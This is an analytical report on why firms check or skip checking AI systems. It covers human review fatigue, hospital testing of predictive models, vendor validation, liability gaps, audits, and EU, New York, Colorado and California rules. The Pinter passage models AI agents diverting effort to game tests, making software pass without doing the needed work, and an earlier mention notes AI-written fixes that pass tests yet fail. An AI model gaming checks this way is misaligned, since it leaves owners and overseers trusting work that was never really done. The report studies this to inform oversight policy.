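Human review can decline without anyone breaking a rule. Geller reports that nearly three-quarters of the firms in EY's September survey require a person in the loop for important decisions, and 40% of respondents to ISACA's survey said people approved most AI actions in advance. Neither figure measures how carefully people checked. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% believed their staff used AI output without checking it.

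Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work, and reviewed the code afterwards. The developers found the review difficult, and some took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. This is risky because other research has found AI-written fixes that pass the tests and still don't work. The paper concludes that developers choose "efficient, not perfect" oversight.

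That is not necessarily negligence, because a developer who spends longer on the plan may need less time to review the finished code, and light review makes sense under the break-even rule where errors are rare or cost little. The interviews couldn't show how many faults the developers missed, or whether they had once reviewed more carefully.

The sample was also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. But 13 of the 17 had at least seven years' programming experience, and most used agents daily. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to struggle more. That seems likely, although novices might also be more suspicious of code that an expert would accept with little checking.

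Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. When an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Reviewers who see the AI's answer before forming an opinion are also more likely to agree with it. Over time, people lose skills they no longer use. They take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A claims handler who has spent three years only approving drafts may no longer notice what is missing from a file.

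Features that help reviewers can also mislead them. Citations helped reduce the need for inspection in Ahuja's tests, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Reviewers therefore still need to open some of the citations.

Their paper argues for a position and relies heavily on older kinds of automation and users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that review can decay than of how fast it does. It also shares an author, Passi, with the study of developers, so the two are not fully independent. Still, the underlying problem is easy to believe. If 4% of drafts contain an error, a handler who approves everything is right 96% of the time and finishes early, and this handler's record will look even better as models improve.

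As review gets worse, it can also stop being worth the money. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error costs $300, a $5 review costs more than it saves once reviewers catch fewer than about 45% of errors. A manager who noticed this might reasonably cancel the review, though improving it could be better.

The insurer's records may not show the decline. If handlers overrule 6% of drafts in January and 2% in June, the model may have improved, or the handlers may have stopped reading. One way to tell is to add drafts with known errors to the queue and count how many the handlers catch, while making sure that none of the planted drafts reaches a customer. A few dozen a month would be enough to notice a large fall in the share caught. The test also directly estimates the share of errors that review catches, which the firm otherwise has to guess.

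Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and preserve their skill in the underlying work. At the insurer, that could mean each handler decides one claim in twenty without seeing a draft. This takes time, and a team behind on its targets will be tempted to skip it, because skipping it has no visible effect for months.

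## Which firms check, and who does the checking for them

Many firms leave it to a supplier to set up checks on their AI systems. The clearest evidence on who does the checking comes from hospitals in the United States, because a national survey has covered the subject since 2023. Hospitals probably check more than most firms do, since their errors can kill people and they already employ staff to keep care safe.

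### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, draws on the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospitals' information technology. Predictive AI estimates the chance of a future event, such as a patient missing an appointment or developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it within their electronic health record systems, which hold patients' files.

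Those hospitals reported how many of their models had gone through each of three checks that used data from their own hospital or health system. Testing for bias means checking whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

| Check | Any models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

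The "any models" column sets a low bar, because a hospital that tested one of its twenty models counts the same as one that tested all twenty. Few hospitals said they tested none of their models: about 3% for accuracy and 5% for bias, if the total includes "don't know" answers, as it appears to. Those answers are worrying because the AHA asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT. If none of the hospitals that answered "don't know" test their models, 18% of hospitals do no accuracy testing and 26% do no bias testing.

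Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but this can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because nobody there was in charge of AI. Some hospitals may not know how many models they have, and without an inventory they can't reliably say that they have tested "most" of them. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on health software that staff build with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% reported enforced policies for keeping an inventory of AI.

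The question also doesn't specify who did the testing. A hospital could truthfully answer yes if its software vendor ran the test on the hospital's data, or if another hospital in the same group ran it.

### Why an earlier study found less testing

A January 2025 study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). These figures are lower than the 80% and 73% that Chang and colleagues found using the same 2023 AHA survey.

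The two studies almost certainly used different definitions. In 2023, 63% of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% had done so for bias, figures that nearly match Nong's. A later study that Nong co-wrote counted a hospital as testing only if it tested most or all of its models, so her team probably used the same rule in the first one. The remaining two-point gap could come from small differences in how the researchers handled missing answers.

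Journalists often misreported the 61% as the share of hospitals that tested at all. Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025) does this, which implies that 39% did no accuracy testing. The true share that did none in 2023 was at most 20%, including hospitals that didn't know whether they had tested.

The broader definition also misses most of the progress between the two years. The share of hospitals testing any models for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%, but the share testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71%. For bias, that second share rose from 44% to 57%. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their models.

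### Which hospitals check more

Checking is an example of *uneven diffusion*, in which a technology or practice reaches some kinds of firm much sooner than others. The table shows 2024 results for several groups of hospitals that used predictive AI. Chang and colleagues do not label the measure in this breakdown, but the groups' results average out to the "all or most" figures.

| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
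|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Belonging to a larger organisation matters much more than a hospital's own size. The largest hospitals are only 9 points ahead of the smallest on accuracy checks, while hospitals in a group are 35 points ahead of independent ones. This is probably because a small hospital in a group can use a testing team at head office, so the whole group shares the fixed costs of checking. But this is a simple comparison, and independent hospitals may differ in other ways, such as being poorer.

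Nong's team found that hospitals with high operating margins and hospitals that built their own models tested more often. A team can hardly build a model without testing it, and it already has the data and skills to do so. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons the researchers suggested for why other hospitals skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical skills, underestimating the harm, having no financial incentive and believing that nobody requires it. The AHA did not ask hospitals for their reasons.

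Nong also said she wanted to know whether the gap between rich and poor hospitals was growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in groups and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones, so the gap grew from 22 points to 35. About three quarters of that increase came from the hospitals in groups. The drop among independent hospitals could easily be chance, because only about 170 of them in the sample used predictive AI.

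The survey also contains less independent evidence than its number of hospitals implies. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% tested most or all of their models for accuracy, 83% did so for bias and 81% monitored them. The similarity of these figures suggests that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, one chain's policy could move the national average.

According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals were most likely to test AI models that predict risks for inpatients, and less likely to test those for billing or for following up outpatients. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses between 2023 and 2024, rising by 25 and 16 points. Under the break-even rule, testing this way makes sense for the hospital, because a missed case of sepsis costs it money while a patient's shorter appointment costs it almost nothing.

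Such testing found a problem with a scheduling tool in the records system at the University of California, San Francisco. The tool used details such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss an appointment, then double-booked their slots. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician, so patients wrongly predicted to miss appointments would have had worse care. Instead of double-booking, the hospital offered the patients it expected to miss appointments flexible times, video appointments and help with transport. The tool might have passed a test of accuracy alone, because the harm came from how the software used the prediction.

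### Generative AI spread faster than evidence about checks

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, has since overtaken predictive AI in US hospitals. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use of generative AI, in 73% of hospitals, was turning recorded consultations into clinical notes.

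Richwine and colleagues say the 77% far exceeded what hospitals had planned a year earlier, but it includes AI outside the records system, which the earlier figures don't. In the 2024 survey, 32% of hospitals used generative AI within their records system and another 25% planned to do so within a year. If every hospital had carried out its plans, the total would have reached roughly 56%. The 2025 figure for AI within the records system was 61%, only a little higher.

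The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on what share of a hospital's generative AI tools had been evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and after introduction. Richwine and colleagues do not report the answers, but their figures on suppliers give some reason to expect that hospitals test generative AI less than predictive AI. Hospitals that build their own tools test more, and only 29% of hospitals using generative AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI.

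Generative AI has also reached hospitals that test their AI less. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025. For generative AI, the difference was 3 points and could be due to chance. In 2024, 59% of the critical access hospitals with predictive AI had tested most or all of it for accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals.

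Hospitals that check their AI thoroughly may adopt new AI later. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with hospitals that planned to use it within a year. Hospitals that applied all three checks to most or all of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already than those that applied one check. This fits the idea that firms that budget for checking take longer to start. But hospitals that applied no checks were also slower than those that applied one, and fewer than one in ten users of predictive AI applied only one, so the comparison depends on a small and perhaps unusual group.

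### Server software that nobody updated

Many websites reveal the name and version of their server software, so researchers can see what organisations run without relying, as hospital surveys do, on what one person knows and is willing to admit. Raviv Murciano-Goroff, Ran Zhuo and Shane Greenstein used archived copies of this information to study the use of Apache, a free and very popular web server, at more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018. Over those years, Apache's developers disclosed 158 security flaws, 28 of them severe, and released 115 updates that fixed flaws.

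In an average month, 68% of the organisations ran a version with a severe flaw that was already public, according to the NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the study. 57% hadn't installed a secure version that was available. The software was free, so something other than its price must have held them back, such as staff time or the risk that an update would break the website.

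Update speeds support this explanation. Organisations updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws, but slower when it also changed features or fixed many minor flaws. They also responded more to small releases than to major ones. If an AI vendor combines a safety fix with a new model, customers may therefore delay both, because the new model could change how the system behaves and they would have to test it again.

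Higher stakes did not reliably lead to better maintenance. Busy websites were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed. Organisations in finance, health care and government did not differ consistently from others, and neither did those in states or industries with a recent data breach. A busy website probably has more to lose from an attack, but it also loses more if an update takes it offline, and that loss is easier to foresee.

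Organisations whose websites ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud were 11% to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed. The summary's chart shows a gap of about 11 percentage points, which fits that range because it is about 19% of the 57% average. Organisations that outsourced their IT were also less likely to have such flaws.

The effect is large, but subtracting 11 points from the average still leaves about 46% of organisations running software with a severe flaw that an update would have fixed. Moving to the cloud may not account for the whole effect, because an organisation that moves its website to a cloud provider often rebuilds it. New users of Apache also had fewer of these flaws, presumably because they had installed a recent version.

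### How a vendor spreads the cost

The fixed costs of checking are lower per task for firms with many tasks, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and a vendor can lower them further by spreading them across many customers. If a vendor spends $200,000 on testing and has 1,000 customers, the cost is $200 per customer. Cloud hosts spread the cost of managing updates similarly.

A vendor may also make its customers' own tests cheaper. Hospitals that use the leading records vendor were 28 percentage points more likely to test most or all of their models for accuracy than hospitals with other vendors. If vendors' testing simply replaced customers' testing, the leading vendor's customers would probably be less likely to test. The vendor may supply the software for these tests, or may have run some of them itself, which the survey would also count. Its customers also tend to be larger and richer, which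 accounts for some of the difference.

Many buyers rely on a vendor's reputation instead of testing the product. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026* describes a health system that promises products from known and trusted vendors "a timely and efficient review" and reserves its fullest evaluation for riskier tools. Most British financial firms in the Bank of England's survey go further and rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

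Sorting by risk is sensible, but a familiar name is weak evidence about any particular model. How much vendors will have to disclose in future is also unclear. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that a US government proposal from December 2025 would stop requiring health software vendors to supply a "model card", a summary of how a model works and how well it performs. Health IT Answers' *What's Happening at the ONC* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in June 2026.

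### What a vendor's test misses

A predictive model's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on, unlike a software update, which fixes the same flaw wherever a customer installs it. The best evidence comes from Epic, the leading records vendor in American hospitals, which trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to all its customers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of these models.

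They scored each model on how well it ranked patients who turned out to have the problem above those who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Epic model | Epic's own figure | Average in outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
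| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The sepsis model is the clearest failure, since it scored below the bottom of Epic's range at all 11 sites. One study at the University of Michigan covered about 38,500 admissions, about 2,500 of them involving sepsis. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. It also raised roughly 6,100 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

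Patel and colleagues' case against the readmission model is weaker. The model's average score falls partly because three of the studies covered cancer patients, people receiving antibiotics at home, and patients at a Swiss hospital, who all differ from the general American patients the model was probably built for. At three Duke hospitals the model scored between 0.72 and 0.76, almost exactly as advertised. Two of the three studies of the mortality model also covered only cancer patients, who are probably harder to rank because nearly all of them are seriously ill. The third covered ordinary older adults, and the model scored 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

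Epic's figure for the deterioration model was accurate on average, yet the model scored 0.72 at one hospital in the Yale network and 0.85 at another. An honest vendor can therefore publish an accurate average that misstates how well the model works for a particular buyer. The sepsis model varied even more, from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. This variation also weakens the hospital survey's evidence, because a test at one hospital in a group could lead the others to answer yes even though the model performs quite differently at their sites.

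Vendors can also sell tools that let customers build systems no vendor has tested. In March 2026, Epic announced a product that lets any member of a health system's staff create AI agents without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. Even if Epic tests the product, it can't test every agent that a hospital's staff will build with it.

### Errors that customers share

When many firms rely on one vendor, they can all make the same mistake. Richwine and colleagues found that 53% of hospitals used Epic in 2025. Suppose 100 hospitals each face a 10% chance that their sepsis model has a serious fault. If they use 100 different models, about ten hospitals will have a faulty one, and the others' results will help to reveal it. If they all use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all of them have the fault and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of affected hospitals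 is ten either way, but if the shared model is faulty, no hospital has a better one to compare it with.

A shared model also makes a published test more valuable, because one hospital's finding can warn all the others. The University of Michigan's 2021 study of the sepsis model was useful to every Epic customer. But each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to do the testing. The hospitals that do publish are mostly large academic ones, such as Duke, Stanford and Vanderbilt, whose patients may not resemble those of a rural hospital. Epic's own reports on its models require an institutional login, so outsiders can't easily check them.

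Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals at least run a model silently before using it. The model scores real patients without showing clinicians the scores, and the hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. This is much cheaper than testing an insurer's claims model, because a hospital's records often show the outcome already, while experts have to agree on the right decision for each insurance claim. Silent testing is also easiest before launch. Once doctors act on the alerts, a patient they treat early may never develop sepsis, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm.

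Small hospitals often have too little patient data to adapt or test a model well, and money can't easily fix that. Epic recommends that customers adapt the second version of its sepsis model using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department visits. A hospital with 5,000 such visits a year would need seven years of records, and the oldest would be out of date. If a hospital tests a model on the 20 sepsis cases it sees in a year and finds that the model caught about a third of them, it can be confident only that the true rate is between about 15% and 55%.

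Nong told Tradeoffs that such hospitals have "two bad choices", using tools they can't validate or going without AI. She suggests following the example of the regional centres that helped hospitals with few resources install electronic records. Similar centres could lend testing staff to hospitals that can't afford their own and combine results from several small hospitals with similar patients, which would provide enough cases to judge a model.

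## Liability, regulation and audits

A firm with plenty of staff and data may still skip a check if other people bear most of the harm from a failure. The *liability gap* is the part of that harm that the firm does not pay for.

Suppose a wrong decision by an insurer's claims model does $1,000 of harm, because the customer goes without a car and spends weeks arguing. The insurer bears $100 of this, in complaint handling and lost renewals. As before, assume that 4% of drafts contain an error, reviewers catch 75% of errors, and a repair costs $20. Under the break-even rule, a $5 review then saves the insurer 0.03 × (100 − 20), or $2.40, but saves society 0.03 × (1,000 − 20), or $29.40. The insurer therefore skips the review. Over 100,000 claims a year, this leaves society about $2.4 million worse off, after subtracting what the reviews would have cost.

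The insurer would review every draft if it bore about $187 of the $1,000, so outside pressure can work without making a firm pay for all the harm it causes.

Firms can escape liability when the people harmed don't notice, can't prove that the firm was at fault, or each lose too little to complain. A firm can even profit from an error. If an insurer's model wrongly refuses a $2,000 claim and the customer gives up, the insurer keeps the $2,000.

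### Checking when nobody pays for failure

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this is the central market failure of an economy that relies on AI agents. In their model, a firm gives a task to an agent when that costs less than a person's wage, w. A person can affordably check the result only if the cost is below the firm's verification budget, B. The cost of checking is

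w × t / S

where t is the time before an error shows itself and S is the checker's experience. A faulty line of code can fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Somebody has to answer for the result in the meantime, so Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of the cost, even if reading the agent's work takes an hour.

Some tasks are cheap for an agent to do but cost more than B to check. Firms deploy agents on these tasks anyway, and Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

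Each firm chooses how many agents to use and how much to spend checking them, weighing revenue against the costs of computing, checking and any liability it actually faces. The checking budget rises with liability and with the number of agents, because the firm then has more at risk, and falls when agents are better behaved. As liability approaches zero, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level, and firms keep the savings from automation while others bear the losses from failures.

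Catalini and colleagues prove that a larger budget lets people check at least as many tasks, which follows almost directly from the definitions. They only sketch how liability affects the budget and leave the full mathematics to a later version. The sketch is still convincing, because a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to buy a check that benefits only other people.

The argument relies heavily on the model's assumption that a firm earns money from unchecked work as if it were good, because bad output looks like good output until the failure appears. If buyers noticed quickly, the firm would lose sales and have a reason to check without any law. The assumption therefore fits decisions about outsiders better than a firm's internal work. An insurer that uses AI to forecast its own costs suffers from a bad forecast, but a customer often can't tell when the insurer has wrongly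 refused a claim.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that checking has shared benefits, since one firm's tests produce tools and knowledge that others can use. In their formula, each firm increases its effort until the cost of a little more equals a fraction of the benefit to everyone, and that fraction is the share of the harm that the firm bears. If the cost of effort rises with its square and each unit of effort does the same amount of good, a firm that bears 10% of the harm makes 10% of the ideal effort. This result is less extreme than that of the break-even rule, under which a firm reviews everything or nothing. However, the formula describes a very large number of tiny firms, none of which could, strictly speaking, affect the total, so the fraction is assumed and not derived.

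The model predicts that firms will pay for expert checking where failures are expensive, as in health care, financial services and defence. US hospitals fit this prediction, since they test models that predict inpatient risks more often than models for billing. But the same pattern would appear if hospitals cared more about patients than about billing.

### Can firms check too much?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a more surprising result. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

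In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. The unauthorised task earns the agent a score, for example by making software pass its tests without doing what the firm needs. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, and diverts capacity until the loss from diverting slightly more would equal the gain. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of all firms' output.

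Owners can buy verification, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to earn dishonestly. If s is the intensity of verification, the weight the agent puts on the score is proportional to exp(−s), and the owner's cost is proportional to s². Each additional unit of verification therefore costs more than the last and reduces that weight by less.

Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though each ignores its agent's effect on the common risk. If a single firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work and nothing else changes. If all firms verify more, they all want more employees to work alongside the AI, and wages rise because the model has a fixed supply of labour. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so the agents shift back towards pursuing the score, and each owner gets less for its money than it expected. If there were no common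 loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would therefore raise welfare. When there is a common loss, extra verification also lowers the shared risk, so its net effect on welfare could be positive or negative.

Welfare rises if all firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. An owner who has already divided spending sensibly between the two gets about the same useful work from the last dollar spent on either, so the shift hardly changes output. As an invented example, suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity and its agent diverts 10, leaving 90 for useful work. If the firm instead buys 98 units and better tests, and the agent diverts 8, it still has 90. But diversion has fallen by a fifth, which lowers the chance of a loss that all firms share. The lower risk also makes useful work more attractive to the agents.

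The swap costs each firm almost nothing, but no firm gains much by going first, which is why it takes coordination.

The two most important assumptions are a fixed supply of labour and a common loss. If firms could hire any number of people at the same wage, the finding that they may verify too much would disappear. Without the common loss, the swap would achieve nothing. Both results also hold only for small changes, starting from a point where owners have already chosen well for themselves.

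The value of the swap depends on how likely a common loss is, which nobody has measured. Pinter collected 12 assessments from four AI models for a simpler version of the economy, without verification. Their central answers imply a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss in a year, which would cost people 10% to 20% of their income. The expected loss is then at most about a quarter of one percent of income, so the gain from reducing it would be small. These estimates are only the opinions of AI models, and in two of the more pessimistic scenarios the models supplied, the chance of a loss is about 68% and 83%.

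The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different harms. In Pinter's model, a misbehaving agent mainly neglects its owner's work, so the owner already has a reason to check it. The model includes no wrongly refused customers, and the only harm that firms cause one another through diversion is the common loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is mainly about harm to others. An AI agent that handles insurance claims can cause both kinds of harm. The insurer will probably notice if the agent wastes computing capacity, but it has much less reason to look for claims that the agent wrongly refused.

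### Audits of company accounts

Governments have often tried to make firms pay for checks that mostly protect other people. One of the best-studied attempts is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

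Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands got extra time to comply with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared firms on either side of that line and found that compliance roughly doubled small firms' audit fees in the first year. Firms that complied reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended. But compliance lowered the market value of small firms overall, which suggests that investors thought the checks cost more than they were worth.

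Congress later permanently exempted the smallest companies from the outside audit of controls, although their managers still had to assess the controls. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved these companies about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But it also estimates that some of them together lost about $719 million in later earnings because they had weak controls that they neither reported nor fixed.

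The second figure is less certain because it depends on an estimate of how many companies had unreported problems. The comparison is still useful for AI because both groups had to assess their own controls, but only one also had an outside auditor check them. If the estimate is roughly right, some managers in the unaudited group missed or hid problems that an auditor would have found, and their companies lost money as a result.

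### Privacy rules and the attention of regulators

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 popular websites. These suppliers often collect visitors' data, so using fewer of them is a rough sign of caution.

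In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of such suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Use had recovered by the end of 2018, and the effect lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators had scrutinised most. This suggests that a large potential fine changes firms' behaviour for a few months, and that firms maintain the change only where they expect regulators to check.

Websites also tended to drop their smaller suppliers first, and concentration in the supplier market temporarily rose by 17%. Rules on AI could similarly push deployers towards the largest vendors, which would make it more likely that many firms make the same error.

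Some websites bought compliance tools but still did not comply with the law. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 UK websites that used one of five common tools for asking visitors to accept tracking. Only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements the researchers tested, such as making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. The tools could have met these requirements, but the websites chose the settings.

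### Certificates for show

A certificate may not show that a company follows the certified procedures in its daily work. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality, and a company that wants a certificate pays an outside body to inspect its procedures. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 certified firms in China and found that they differed in whether they used the procedures in their daily work or mostly for the inspection.

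Firms used the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it, monitored them, and seemed likely to punish them for ignoring it. All the firms had visits from a certifier, so the visits can't explain the difference. The survey relies on firms' own answers about their conduct and their customers, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is. ISO's standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, also covers a firm's procedures rather than how often its AI systems are wrong.

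Audits can be unreliable when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to run an experiment on 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

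### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has run the clearest test of mandatory audits for companies that use AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

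For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for employers' audits and notices to candidates as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

The more than 370 employers without a posted audit didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, or might use one and ignore the law, and an outsider can't tell which. This problem is called "null compliance".

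Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department received only two complaints in the law's first two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 possible cases.

An employer has little to gain from publishing its audit results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a very poor result and keep using the tool, but a rejected candidate could use the same result in a discrimination case. Fines are at most $1,500 per violation, although each day of use counts as a separate violation. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer that its tool falls outside the law.

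### What deployers must do now

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on deployers of AI. Its 2024 text requires deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't mention motor insurance, so a motor insurer's claims model is probably exempt from these duties.

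Hardly any of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and delayed the rules for the high-risk uses on that list by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, timeline updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would explain how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems.

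Some duties started on time. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that deployers have had to tell customers about chatbots since August 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment postponed the Act's excessive demands without fixing them. The delay also affects firms that don't object to the demands. A bank can redesign its lending around AI in 2026, before the law requires any oversight, and may then have to add the checks later, probably at greater cost.

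In the United States, Colorado passed a similar law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original required deployers to take steps to prevent their systems from discriminating, including risk management and impact assessments. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed the replacement in May. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes the new law as a move from prescriptive rules to transparency and consumer rights.

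The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that materially influence a decision, even if a person makes it | Those that decide without real human involvement |
| Firms covered | Any size, and nonprofits | Only those with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data |
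| Insurance decisions | Yes | Not listed |
| Human review | After a bad outcome, if the person asks | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

California's rules give firms an unusual incentive to do real oversight. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A firm whose reviewers meet this test is entirely exempt from the rules, including the notice and opt-out requirements. But each firm decides for itself whether its reviewers qualify until someone challenges it, and New York's experience with letting firms judge themselves is discouraging.

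Colorado's human review on request takes much less time than reviewing every decision. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 of its 100,000 claims a year and 1,000 customers ask for a person to look again. At an hour each, these reviews would take 1,000 hours, while spending five minutes on every claim would take about 8,300. But review on request finds errors only for people who complain, and only after they have been refused. Recording how often reviewers reverse the model's decisions would also help the insurer monitor the model.

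Colorado's act on automated decision-making requires deployers to give notices, explain adverse decisions and keep records for three years, but the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists no duty to test systems before use. Developers must give deployers documents on each system's known limitations, which could make testing easier. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must first give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible. The act creates no new right to sue, but it settles how developers and deployers share fault in discrimination cases under existing law. Even so, business groups have asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft rules, partly because of the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

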